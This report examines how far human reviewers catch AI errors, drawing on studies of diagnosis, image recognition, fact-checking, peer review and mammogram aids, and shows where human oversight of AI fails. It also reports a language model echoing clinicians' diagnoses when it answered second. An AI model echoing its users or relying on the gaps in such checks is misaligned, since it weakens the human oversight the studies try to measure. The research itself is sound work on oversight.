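The largest comparison of language models' errors with physicians' is *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025). It used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. Each case describes a patient's symptoms, history and test results. About 3,700 physicians had given 40,762 answers, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. The researchers gave the same cases to five models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses.

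The case's author had supplied the correct diagnosis in advance, and a panel of medical editors had approved it. Software matched each free-text diagnosis to an entry in a standard list of medical terms, so that two names for the same disease counted as one answer.

On average, a physician left the correct diagnosis off the list in 49% of cases, and the models left it off in 34% to 54%. When a model left it off, a physician included it 30% to 38% of the time. When a physician left it off, the models included it 31% to 51% of the time.

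These ranges give the conditional miss rates for the best and worst models. The best model omitted the correct diagnosis in 34% of cases, and physicians also omitted it in 70% of those. When the model had listed it, physicians omitted it in only about 38% of cases. For the worst model, physicians omitted the correct diagnosis in 62% of the cases where the model had omitted it and 34% of the cases where the model had listed it. So physicians were nearly twice as likely to miss the diagnosis when the model had missed it.

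Zöller and colleagues nevertheless conclude that physicians and models make different kinds of errors, and that physicians differ more from the models than the models do from each other. They used a different measure. When two diagnosticians both put a wrong diagnosis first, they counted how often it was the same one. Two models gave the same wrong diagnosis more often than a physician and a model did.

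Both findings can be true because a physician and a model often struggle with the same patient but tend to make different mistakes. So comparing their answers can still expose an error when both are wrong. Having several diagnosticians vote also helps, because their correct answers agree and their wrong ones are scattered. Adding a single physician's answer improved every model's results, even though most of the models were more accurate than the average physician.

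More physicians made a better check, but they too were more likely to miss a diagnosis that a model had missed. When the researchers combined the answers of five physicians into one list, it omitted the correct diagnosis in 22% of all cases and in 35% to 45% of the cases that a model had missed.

The physicians might do better in practice. They could stop after one diagnosis, whereas the models always had five attempts. The editors may also have preferred cases that were interesting to teach and left out many of the simple ones that are common in an ordinary clinic. The models are now old, and newer ones would presumably miss fewer cases, perhaps with a different overlap.

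*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares physicians with four language models and Doctorina, an AI system built for clinical use, on 150 primary-care cases. Doctorina's first diagnosis matched the reference in 82% of cases, while the physicians' matched in roughly 57%. In eight cases, all five AI systems were wrong, and in seven of those, every physician's answer was wrong too.

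So at least 7 of Doctorina's 27 errors, about a quarter, would have got past every physician who saw the case. The share that a physician would miss must be higher, unless the physicians made no mistakes on the other 20. At least one language model was right on 19 of the 27, and the physicians may have found those easier too.

In some of the seven cases, the answer key may instead have been wrong or too narrow, so those wouldn't be shared errors.

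The study also graded each case by complexity. Physicians' accuracy fell from 64% on the simplest cases to 37% on the most complex, while Doctorina's fell only from 84% to 80%. If the two made errors independently within each grade, physicians would be wrong on 44% of the cases Doctorina got wrong, barely more than their 43% error rate on all cases. The grades would therefore be little help to a clinic that wanted to keep the AI away from cases where both are likely to fail.

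## What has been measured among annotators and reviewers of text

Labelling a picture or checking a fact takes far less time than diagnosing a patient, so researchers can ask many people to judge the same items. The longest series of comparisons between people and models began with pictures, not text. It bears on the earlier open question of whether models' mistakes become more or less like people's as the models improve.

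### Pictures that people and networks misread

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues calculated the error consistency of people and neural networks on the same pictures. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then chose one of 16 categories, such as car or dog. People and networks make too few errors on ordinary photographs to compare, so most of the pictures were altered. Some were line drawings, some were black silhouettes, and others were "cue-conflict" pictures, which combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin.

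On 1,280 cue-conflict pictures, the average error consistency was:

| Pair | Error consistency |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.33 |
| A person and AlexNet (a network from 2012) | 0.08 |
| A person and ResNet-50 (a later standard network) | 0.07 |
| A person and CORnet-S (a network modelled on the brain's visual system) | 0.07 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.71 |

The highest value for any pair of networks in the study was 0.79. The researchers concluded that networks closely resemble one another and that people and networks probably recognise objects in very different ways.

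The error consistency of 0.07 looks close to independence in large part because people and the network differed so much in accuracy. People were right on about 78% of the cue-conflict pictures and ResNet-50 on 18%. With that gap, error consistency can't exceed about 0.12, even if the network fails on every picture that people fail on. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that people failed on about 25% of the pictures the network got wrong and about 10% of those it got right. A person would have corrected most of the network's errors, but the errors did overlap.

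Many of those errors counted as errors only because the scoring took shape as the right answer, so a network that answered "elephant" for a cat shape with elephant-skin texture was marked wrong. Training networks to rely more on shape made their errors more like people's. As their preference for shape over texture rose from about 21% to 81%, their error consistency with people rose from 0.07 to 0.20.

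In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with 90 people, 52 models and 17 sets of altered pictures. By then the best models matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the sets. On 12 of the 17, the errors of more accurate models were no more like people's. On the other five, which included sketches, silhouettes and blurred pictures, a model's accuracy predicted its error consistency with people almost perfectly. Models trained on very large collections came closest to people, especially CLIP, which learned from 400 million pictures with text. On sketches, a few models made errors more like people's than like other models'.

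Better models made mistakes more like people's on some kinds of picture but not on others. Part of the increase in similarity may come from higher accuracy alone. People were more accurate than most models on those five sets, so improving a model's accuracy narrows the gap and raises the maximum possible error consistency. In the cue-conflict example, that maximum would rise from 0.12 to 0.61 if the network were right on 60% of the pictures instead of 18%.

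Later work, including the re-examination by Klein and colleagues described earlier, has mostly confirmed that a difference remains. *LAION-C* (2025) presents a harder set of distorted pictures on which the best models match or outperform people. Error consistency between people and models on this set ranges from 0 to 0.4, and the paper concludes that the gains in accuracy haven't made models more human-like.

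Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed the 2021 data, regrouping the pictures by how hard people had found them. No model's errors resembled people's as closely as people's errors resembled each other's. Models trained on both pictures and text were the most consistently close. When the distortion was moderate, people tended to fail on the same pictures and often chose the same wrong label (a "false lead"), and models followed some of the same false leads. When the distortion was severe, errors varied more from person to person.

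This suggests that a second person adds more variety on badly degraded pictures than on moderately difficult ones. The second person still isn't a good check on the badly degraded ones, because two people who each fail independently on 70% of pictures would both fail on 49%.

### When a person and an AI together beat the better of the two

Different errors are useful only if someone can tell whose answer to take. Shi and colleagues therefore require both that human and AI errors differ and that there is a way to exploit the differences. If an AI is right on 90% of yes/no questions and a person on 80%, and nothing else is known about any particular answer, the AI is more likely to be right whenever they disagree, so the person's answers never change the outcome. They can change it if both also give an honest indication of confidence, because the person's answer can then be used when the person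 is confident and the AI's confidence is low.

According to Jain and colleagues, a 2022 paper by Steyvers and others worked out when a person and an AI together can outperform either alone, and showed that this depends on their errors being decorrelated. A textbook model of noisy judgement illustrates how the result depends on both their accuracy and the correlation between their errors.

Imagine that each judge gives every case a score, positive for yes and negative for no. On average the score lies a distance *s* on the correct side of zero, with random noise around it (normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1). An *s* of 1.28 makes a judge right 90% of the time, and an *s* of 0.84 makes a judge right 80% of the time. Let *r* be the correlation between the two judges' noise. The best weighted sum of the two scores is then as accurate as a single judge with:

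*s* combined = √((*s*AI² + *s*person² − 2 × *r* × *s*AI × *s*person) ÷ (1 − *r*²))

If the AI is the better judge, giving some weight to the person's score improves on the AI alone only when *r* is smaller than *s*person ÷ *s*AI. The further the person's accuracy falls below the AI's, the less correlated their scores must be for the person to help.

| Accuracy of the combination, with an AI that is 90% accurate | No correlation | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.66 |
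|---|---|---|---|
| Person 80% accurate | 93.7% | 91.4% | 90.0% |
| Person 65% accurate | 91.0% | 90.0% | no gain |

At a correlation of 0.3, the more accurate person adds 1.4 points and the less accurate one adds nothing. (This *r* is a correlation between scores, unlike phi and error consistency, which compare right and wrong answers.) The gains are small even though the model assumes that both judges report their confidence honestly and that someone knows exactly how to weight it.

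### Checking facts in AI answers

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers that the company's Gemini models had given to users. An AI fact-checker ran 50 times on each sentence, each time searching the web, picking out evidence and giving a verdict. Its final answer was the most common verdict among the properly formatted runs, and its confidence was the share of those runs that gave that verdict. Separately, 475 people recruited online checked the sentences without AI help, giving an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence.

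The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, individual people on 75.1%, and the majority verdict among each sentence's raters on 80.6%. The researchers accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the raters' majority verdict for the remaining 280 sentences. This raised accuracy to 89.3%.

The error rates in the two groups show where the gain came from. The middle column is calculated from the published figures in the other two columns.

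| Share wrong | 280 low-confidence sentences | Other 1,638 sentences | All 1,918 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 39.5% | about 8% | 12.3% |
| Majority of people | 28.7% | about 18% | 19.4% |

People also did worse on the sentences the AI was unsure about, but their accuracy fell much less than the AI's. If people and the AI made errors independently within each group of sentences, people would be wrong on about 23% of the AI's errors, compared with 19% of all sentences. This overlap is much weaker than the one between physicians and language models in the previous section.

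There was probably some further overlap within the low-confidence group. In a later round, individual people working unaided were wrong on 38.5% of the low-confidence sentences that the AI got wrong and 28.7% of those it got right. (The paper gives their overall accuracy on these sentences as 69.3%, slightly higher than those two figures imply.)

A more serious limit is that the AI was often confident when it was wrong. By the table's figures, it made about 236 errors, and about 125 of them were in the 1,638 sentences that no person would see under this arrangement. Even if reviewers had corrected every error in the other 280 sentences, accuracy would have reached only about 93.5%.

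The researchers also tried showing people different parts of the AI's work on the low-confidence sentences. Showing only search results and selected quotations helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. With this help, people's majority verdicts brought combined accuracy to 91.3%. Some of that gain may have come from practice, since many participants could have taken part in earlier rounds. In a final round, practised people working without assistance brought combined accuracy to 90.3%, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference.

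These gains may be slightly overstated, because the 62% threshold was among those that performed best on the same sentences used to report the result. A threshold fixed in advance might do a little worse. The gains may also be slightly understated, because an answer of "can't confidently assess" counted as wrong, although in a real check it could prompt a closer look.

The benefit nearly disappeared on a wider range of tasks. Using the mixed set of tasks described in the first section, Xu and colleagues found that combining the AI's judgements with people's gained only 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. Choosing perfectly between them would have gained 8.9 points. Most of that gain was lost because there was no reliable way to tell which answer to trust.

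### Errors and honest disagreement

In these measurements, "wrong" means different from the answer key, and in text annotation the key is often the opinion of other annotators. When reasonable people disagree, an AI that gives the less popular answer counts as wrong, and so does a reviewer who agrees with it. This looks like a shared error even if neither has made a mistake.

An invented example shows how much this can distort an audit. Moderators label 1,000 comments as offensive or acceptable, and the majority label for each comment becomes the answer key. They nearly all agree on 900 comments and split 60 to 40 on the other 100. The AI's labels differ from the key on 9 of the clear comments and 40 of the contested ones. A reviewer's labels differ from it on 2% of the clear comments and 40% of the contested ones. The reviewer then "misses" about 16 of the AI's 49 errors, a conditional miss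 rate of 33%, compared with 2% on the clear comments alone.

Many of the items on which annotators disagree have a right answer, so it would be a mistake to set them all aside. People may disagree about the date of a battle because some didn't look it up. In the Australian mammogram study described earlier, the models missed more of the cancers that radiologists had outlined differently, and those were real cancers. If better evidence would settle the question, a wrong answer is an error, however many people give it. If people would still disagree, the organisation has to choose a policy, and a second reviewer can only report another opinion.

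Fact-checking contains both kinds of item. Participants in Jain and colleagues' experiments could mark a sentence as inaccurate, unsupported or disputed, and the analysis counted all three as inaccurate. But an AI that accepts a sentence on which good sources conflict makes a different kind of mistake from one that accepts a false date, and a reviewer with a search engine can correct the false date much more easily.

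To separate errors from disagreement, an audit needs to collect several independent judgements of each item and report them alongside the answer key, because a single majority label doesn't show whether the vote was five to nothing or three to two. The audit can then give one conditional miss rate for items that evidence has settled and describe the rest as disagreement.

### What human and AI reviewers notice in scientific papers

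Scientific peer review has even less of an agreed correct answer to check reviewers against. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a large AI conference, had two committees separately review about a tenth of its submissions. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) cite these experiments in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* to explain why they compared individual criticisms instead of verdicts.

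One study collected the published reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals and had three AI models review the same manuscripts. Then 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each of 2,960 criticisms was correct and, if so, whether it mattered and had enough evidence behind it. Criticisms from GPT-5.2 met all three standards 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers also raised more incorrect points than the best-rated human reviewer did. They often misunderstood the conventions of a subfield, lost track of long supplementary files or exaggerated minor problems.

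One AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the points that a given human reviewer had raised, about the same as the 25.8% that another human reviewer raised. About a quarter of the AI's points had no human counterpart. On a different measure of overlap, pairs of AI reviewers shared 21.0% of their points and pairs of human reviewers only 3.1%. So a second AI reviewer would probably add less than a second person, which is the opposite of what the picture experiments might suggest about people's similarity to one another. (The AI reviewers could make at most five points each, while the human reviews averaged almost nine, and all 82 papers went on to be published, so the study says little about papers with fatal flaws.)

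*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared which paragraphs human reviewers and three AI systems commented on in 70 papers submitted to AI conferences. With the three systems' comments combined, an average of 7.2 paragraphs per paper received comments from both people and AI, 9.0 from people only, and 14.7 from AI only. The Jaccard similarity, the number of paragraphs both marked divided by the number either marked, averaged 0.230.

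People wrote 80% of the comments about novelty and the paper as a whole, but only 39% of all comments. The AI systems wrote a larger share of the comments on experiments, claims and mathematics than of comments overall. Nguyen and colleagues see this as a reason to use people and AI together.

A Jaccard similarity of 0.230 can be more overlap than chance would produce. If a paper had 100 paragraphs and each side picked its paragraphs at random, the two sides would share about 3.5 paragraphs, half the number observed, and the similarity would be about 0.10.

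A human reviewer and an AI can miss many of the same errors even when their comments rarely overlap. Suppose a paper contains ten errors, the human finds two, and the AI finds three others. Both miss the remaining five, so the human misses five of the seven errors that the AI missed, or 71%. Comments don't show the errors that both missed, so neither study can give a conditional miss rate.

### Errors planted in papers

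Planting errors avoids this problem. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of language models and two commercial review tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93.

The seven errors that none of them found were all omissions. In each case, Litvak had deleted something from the paper, such as the statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took. An omission leaves no false sentence to notice, so a reviewer has to know what should have been there to find it.

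Litvak describes the systems' errors as only partly correlated, and pooling their findings clearly helped. The correlation is still substantial. If the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and the two commercial tools failed independently, all five would miss only about two of the same 100 errors, but all five missed at least seven. Running the same model several times found no additional errors.

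Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test on papers from eight fields, with one review system and six different models. The best model found 71.6% of the planted errors, and the six together found 83.3%. If the models had failed independently, together they would have missed less than 1% of the errors instead of 16.7%. Some of the 16.7% may not have been real errors, because when the researchers checked 40 of their planted errors by hand, they judged two not to be errors and five to be ambiguous.

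No human reviewers took part in either planted-error test, so the tests don't show whether people would catch what the AI systems missed. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would ask about the missing disclosure. He may be right, but people also overlook omissions. The errors were also chosen partly because they were hard for AI. Litvak's first set was so easy for the models that he replaced it with subtler errors, including the deletions. If he had adjusted the set until people struggled, different errors might have remained at the end.

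The test also didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 without extra reasoning found 66 of the planted errors but made 704 comments on ten papers. Someone would have to read about 70 comments per paper to find those errors, and would probably dismiss some of the correct comments.

### How the overlap varies with the task

These tasks can't be ranked by how much human and AI mistakes overlap, because the measures and error rates differ too much. But people did worse on the items the AI got wrong in the picture, fact-checking and mixed-task studies, which scored people and AI on the same items. The difference was large on Shi and colleagues' mixed set and smaller in fact-checking.

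The most likely explanation for the variation is that cases are difficult for different reasons. A blurred picture has lost information that both people and networks need. A picture of a cat with elephant skin still has all the information, but people and many networks use different parts of it. In fact-checking, a person can search again and find a source that the AI missed, which may be why people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on the hard sentences. A long scientific paper is difficult partly because there is so much to check, and reviewers who look in different places will find different things. No one has measured whether human and AI reviewers also miss the same things. The simplest test would be to give human reviewers the papers with planted errors that the AI systems have already read.

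## What changes when the reviewer sees the AI's answer

In most of the studies so far, people and AI judged the same cases separately. A reviewer who can see the AI's answer may judge differently, so the overlap in mistakes measured beforehand may not hold when a person checks the AI's work.

In the invented hospital audit, the clinicians working alone failed on 15 of the model's 75 errors, a conditional miss rate of 20%. Suppose they now see the model's diagnosis and accept it in a quarter of the 60 cases where the model is wrong and they would have been right. They then fail on 30 of the 75, which doubles the rate to 40%. If the model's correct answers also lead them to fix half of the 80 errors they made on other patients, their total errors still fall from 95 to 70. A study that reported only accuracy would show an improvement, although the clinicians had become worse at catching the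 model's errors.

Seeing a wrong answer doesn't always harm the review, because the answer may come with a quotation that plainly fails to support it. In fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues, showing people the AI's evidence did no harm when its verdict was wrong. The effect therefore has to be measured, and the first difficulty is deciding what to measure.

### A reader with a computer aid

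Strigini and colleagues built a model of this for the mammogram aid described in the first section. The aid puts marks called prompts on suspicious features, and a specialist called the reader examines the film. The model covers only women who have cancer. The aid fails if it doesn't prompt the cancer, and the reader fails if they don't recall the woman for further tests.

The formula in the first section used one pair of failure rates for all cases. Here each class of cases, *x*, has its own pair, and the difference between them is *t*(*x*):

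*t*(*x*) = P(reader fails | aid wrong) − P(reader fails | aid right)

The reader's failure rate on a class is a weighted sum of the two rates, with the aid's chances of being right and wrong as the weights. It simplifies to:

P(reader fails) = P(reader fails | aid right) + P(aid wrong) × *t*(*x*)

If *t*(*x*) is 1, the reader is right exactly when the aid is. If it is 0, the reader fails equally often either way. The researchers illustrated this with invented numbers of a realistic size:

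| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers in ordinary screening | 90% | 10% |
| Aid fails | 7% | 41% |
| Reader fails when the aid is right | 14% | 40% |
| Reader fails when the aid is wrong | 18% | 90% |
| *t*(*x*) | 4 points | 50 points |

On easy cancers, the reader fails with probability 0.14 + 0.07 × 0.04, or 0.143. On difficult ones, the probability is 0.40 + 0.41 × 0.50, or 0.605. Weighting these by how common each class is gives an overall failure probability of 0.189 for ordinary screening. In a trial where 20% of the cancers were difficult, the same readers with the same aid would fail with probability 0.235.

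Now suppose the aid's developers can cut its failures tenfold, but only on one class.

| Probability that the reader fails | Easy | Difficult | All, in ordinary screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original aid | 0.143 | 0.605 | 0.189 |
| Aid improved on easy cancers | 0.140 | 0.605 | 0.187 |
| Aid improved on difficult cancers | 0.143 | 0.421 | 0.171 |

Improving the aid on easy cancers removes about 57 of its failures per 1,000 cancers, compared with 37 when it is improved on difficult cancers. But readers would have found most of those easy cancers anyway, so only about 2 more women per 1,000 are recalled. The 37 extra prompts on difficult cancers lead to about 18 more recalls. Even with a perfect aid, the failure rate would be 0.166, because readers sometimes dismiss a correct prompt.

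These predictions assume that readers keep reacting to the aid as they did before. Strigini and colleagues say this is reasonable only for small changes, since readers might pay less attention if they noticed that the aid had improved. They also say readers might not notice the improvement. Fewer than 1% of screened women have cancer and the aid misses few of those cancers, so a reader sees very few of its misses.

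### A large gap without any influence

The researchers warn against reading *t*(*x*) as the effect of the aid on the reader because, as the first section explained, the aid and the reader may simply fail on the same difficult cases.

Their own example shows how this happens. Someone who didn't separate the two classes would find that readers miss 46% of the cancers the aid misses and 16% of those it prompts. The gap is 31 points, but for nine cancers in ten it is only 4. Most of the 31 points arise because difficult cancers are more common among the aid's misses.

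The 50-point gap within the difficult class could have the same cause. Suppose 41% of the difficult cancers barely show on the film, and the aid prompts none of these but all of the other 59%. Suppose also that readers miss 90% of the faint cancers and 40% of the others, whether or not the aid prompts them. Every figure in the first table would stay the same, but training the aid to prompt the faint cancers would leave the overall failure rate at 0.189 instead of lowering it to 0.171.

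Dividing the cases more finely helps only if someone knows which features make them difficult. Measuring how readers do on the same cases without the aid is more reliable.

### The same mammograms with and without the aid

In a British trial, 50 readers each judged 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, once with prompts from an aid called R2 ImageChecker and once without. The two readings were in random order and at least a week apart. The prompts made no significant difference to how many cancers readers found or how many healthy women they recalled.

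Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed the trial according to whether the aid was right in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (2005). The aid had correctly prompted 45 of the 60 cancers and missed the other 15.

| Share of decisions on cancers that were wrong | Aid right | Aid wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers without the aid | 14.0% | 57.1% | 43.1 points |
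| Readers with the aid | 12.4% | 59.4% | 47.0 points |

In the bottom row, readers failed nearly five times as often when the aid failed, but the pattern was almost the same when they couldn't see its output. The bottom row alone would therefore overstate how much readers depended on the aid. About 43 of the 47 points reflect cancers that were hard for both, and about 4 reflect the aid's influence.

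Those 4 points are an average, and neither change was significant by itself. But readers tended to change their minds in the direction of the aid. On cancers with a correct prompt, their decision was better with the aid 147 times and worse 113 times. On cancers the aid missed, it was better 73 times and worse 89 times. Alberdi and colleagues calculate that a difference this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.027), but their test treats every decision as independent, even though the same readers and cancers recur throughout.

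The trial also shows how much of the aid's help readers didn't use. Without the aid, they made 741 wrong decisions on cancers, 314 of them on cancers that the aid would have prompted correctly. If they had acted on every correct prompt and lost nothing elsewhere, their error rate would have fallen from 24.7% to 14.3%, but it fell only to 24.2%. The aid put about two prompts on an average case, most of them false, and readers dismissed some of the correct prompts along with the false ones.

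The lack of a prompt seems to have had more influence. On healthy cases with no prompts, wrong recalls fell from 15.5% to 9.7%, the only significant change in any group. Observers who sat with readers saw them treat an unmarked film as evidence that the woman was healthy, although the designers meant the aid only to draw attention to features. This is sensible when most films carry false prompts, and it spares healthy women unnecessary tests, but it could also lead readers to miss a cancer that the aid did not mark.

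### Cancers without a prompt

The trial included too few such cancers to measure the danger, so the same group ran a follow-up, reported in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004). They chose 60 new cases, including 30 cancers, of which the aid had correctly prompted only 10. Twenty readers from the original trial judged the cases with the aid.

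They found just 52% of the cancers. The researchers couldn't tell whether the aid had misled the readers or the cancers were simply hard to see, which is the same ambiguity that *t*(*x*) has. So they asked 19 other readers to judge the same cases without the aid. These readers found 68%. Six experienced readers then looked at the cancers again, knowing where they were, and the researchers set aside six that were probably invisible on a mammogram. These are the results for the remaining 24:

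| Share of decisions on cancers that were wrong | With the aid | Without the aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer prompted correctly | 19% | 10% | 9 points |
| Prompts only in the wrong places | 45% | 33% | 12 points |
| No prompts at all | 67% | 46% | 21 points |

The missing prompts seemed to do serious harm, but the two groups of readers may have differed to begin with. The readers with the aid did worse even on cancers it had prompted correctly, where it should have helped, though that difference wasn't statistically significant. They also recalled slightly fewer healthy women, as we would expect if they were more reluctant to recall anyone. The researchers couldn't assign readers at random, because they planned the second experiment only after seeing the results of the first.

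As a rough correction, we can subtract the 9 points from the other two rows, which leaves about 3 points for misplaced prompts and 12 for missing ones, or less if the correct prompts helped. This correction may be too large, because seeing so few prompts could itself have made readers reluctant. The experiment gives good reason to think that a missing prompt can mislead readers, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

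Readers may also have trusted the aid too much on these cases. They knew it from the trial, where it had found about three-quarters of the cancers, and nobody told them that it would now find only a third of them. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the aid had missed the same proportion as before. Five found its prompts more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

### Did the aid hinder the best readers?

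If the aid helps with some cases and does harm on others, the average may hide both. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, went back to the original 50 readers and 180 cases to look for this. They scored each reader's ability to tell cancers from healthy cases as:

discriminating ability = share of cancers recalled − share of healthy cases recalled

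A reader who recalled women at random would score 0 on average, and a perfect reader would score 1. Without the aid, readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. The researchers measured each cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it without the aid. They fitted curves to estimate how the aid's effect varied with the reader's score and the cancer's difficulty.

With the aid, the 44 less discriminating readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), but the 6 most discriminating readers found 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult cancers (3.4 to 25.7). Their detection rate for the difficult cancers fell from about 40% to about 26%, slightly below the 29% that the other readers found without the aid. The aid marked only 4 of the 15 difficult cancers.

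This would be bad news for anyone who relies on the most skilled reviewers to catch an AI's hardest errors, but the evidence for it is thin. The 14.5 points amount to about 13 decisions by six people. The researchers also chose where to divide the readers and the cancers after seeing where the effect was largest, and they describe the analysis as exploratory. The six readers were selected for doing well without the aid, and people selected for a good performance usually do a little worse the next time. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this explains much of the effect, because readers' discriminating ability was only weakly related to how many cancers they found. The original trial found no evidence that the aid affected able and less able readers differently.

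### Counting the same evidence twice

Reviewers can misuse an AI's answer even when they don't trust it too much. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists judge chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimates of how likely various conditions were. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, and their own estimates moved towards it when they saw it. Yet their diagnoses got no better on average, improving where the AI was very confident and getting worse where it was unsure. Giving the radiologists the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did help.

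According to the researchers, two mistakes best explain this pattern. Radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight relative to their own. They also treated the two estimates as independent evidence when both came largely from the same X-ray, a mistake the researchers call *signal dependence neglect*.

A simplified example shows why the second mistake matters. A radiologist sees a shadow and thinks disease is 75% likely, or odds of 3 to 1. The AI flags the same patient, and its flags are three times as common among patients with the disease as among those without it. If the flag were separate evidence, the radiologist should multiply the odds by 3, which gives 9 to 1, or 90%. But if the AI flagged the patient only because of that same shadow, the probability should stay at 75%.

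Giving the AI too little weight doesn't cancel this out. A radiologist who multiplied the odds by only √3, about 1.7, would still end up at 84%. In the researchers' model, underweighting alone can't make the AI harmful, because the radiologist adjusts in the right direction but not far enough, whereas treating overlapping evidence as separate can make the radiologist adjust too far.

If a shadow is a harmless fold of skin but misleads both the radiologist and the AI, their agreement will make the radiologist more confident in a mistake. Agreement deserves the least weight in cases that look the same to both, and the radiologist has no easy way to recognise those cases.

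The study measured accuracy against the averaged opinion of five specialists, so it may miss mistakes that all radiologists tend to make. Its strength is that many of the comparisons involve the same radiologist and the same patient, with and without the AI. In one part of the experiment, radiologists saw each patient four times, at least two weeks apart. Seeing an AI estimate in an earlier session had no detectable effect on their later answers.

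### Wrong advice from a language model

Researchers can also choose when the advice will be wrong. Qazi and colleagues did this in a randomised trial published in 2026, whose preprint is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI each worked through six invented cases. They could consult suggestions from ChatGPT, and about 70% did. One group's suggestions were free of errors, while the other group's included serious mistakes that the researchers had inserted.

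Amoei and colleagues report that wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by 14 percentage points on an overall score of diagnostic reasoning and by 18 points on their first choice of diagnosis. AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, reports average scores of 84.9% and 73.3%, a gap of 11.6 points, so the 14 presumably includes a statistical adjustment. The newsletter also reports that only three of the six cases contained errors. If the whole 14-point loss fell on those three, it would be about 28 points on each.

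Both groups had the same cases, and physicians were randomly assigned correct or wrong advice, so differences in case difficulty can't explain the result. The trial therefore avoids the main weakness of *t*(*x*). But it compares wrong advice with correct advice rather than with no advice. The gap probably reflects both harm from wrong advice and help from correct advice, but without knowing how physicians would have scored alone, we can't tell how much each contributed.

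### When the AI answers second

The trial by Everett and colleagues suggests that the person can also influence the AI. Seventy clinicians worked with a customised language model. The clinician and the model were each supposed to assess the case independently, and the model then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. The model answered first in one version of the trial and second in the other.

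When the model answered after the clinician, it repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, but it rarely did so when it answered first. If the model has drawn on the clinician's list, the agreement in its summary is weak evidence that the diagnosis is right. The clinician may still find it reassuring because they count the same evidence twice, as radiologists do when they and the AI react to the same shadow.

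The model could still have been a useful check in that 48% of cases. Many of the repeated diagnoses may have been correct, and the model could repeat the clinician's whole list and still add a disease the clinician had missed. Everett and colleagues found that clinicians were 85% and 82% accurate in the two versions, compared with 75% with traditional resources. As in the hospital example, a team can become more accurate while its members become less independent.

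### Separating difficulty from influence

To tell the two apart, an organisation needs to know how reviewers do on the same cases in three conditions: without advice, with wrong advice and with correct advice. The first section's larger example had 500 AI errors, of which reviewers missed 300. Here are three situations that could produce that number:

| Reviewers' miss rate on the AI's 500 errors | Hard cases, useful advice | Misleading advice | Hard cases, ignored advice |
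|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 60% | 12% | 60% |
| The AI's wrong answer | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| A correct answer instead | 10% | 10% | 60% |

Ordinary records contain only the middle row. Adding the bottom row, as Qazi and colleagues did, doesn't separate the first two situations, because *t*(*x*) is 50 points in both. Only the top row separates them. The top two rows together measure the harm, but they can't separate the first situation from the third. Telling those two apart requires finding out whether a correct answer would have helped.

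The original mammogram trial fills the top two rows for a real aid. On the 15 cancers that the aid missed, readers failed 57.1% of the time alone and 59.4% with it, so on average nearly all of their failures came from the difficulty of the cancers. The trial can't fill the bottom row because the aid gave only one output for each film. Researchers would have had to add the correct prompts themselves.

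Such a comparison also has to allow for people changing their minds. In the mammogram trial, readers switched between recalling and not recalling on 14% of their paired decisions about cancers, and most of those switches cancelled out. Counting every correct decision that became wrong with the aid would therefore greatly exaggerate the harm, so the comparison should use the net change. Each reviewer should go through the conditions in random order, with enough time in between to forget the cases. If different people judge in each condition, they should be assigned at random, which was not done in the follow-up with 39 readers.

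The share of wrong advice is harder to get right. An experiment needs a lot of wrong advice to produce a result at a reasonable cost, but reviewers who keep seeing mistakes may become more suspicious than they would be at work. Reviewers of an accurate AI get very little practice at disagreeing with it, so a rare wrong answer could do more harm in ordinary use than in the experiment.

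## Choosing a better check and deciding how far to rely on it

An organisation whose reviewers miss many of the AI's errors will probably first consider adding more reviewers. In the two-class example, the improved AI makes about 410 errors per 100,000 cases, nearly all of them on cases where a reviewer misses 60% of errors. Suppose several reviewers work separately and any one of them can correct an error.

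| Reviewers | Errors left | Forecast if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 23 |
| 2 | 144 | 1 |
| 3 | 86 | fewer than 1 |

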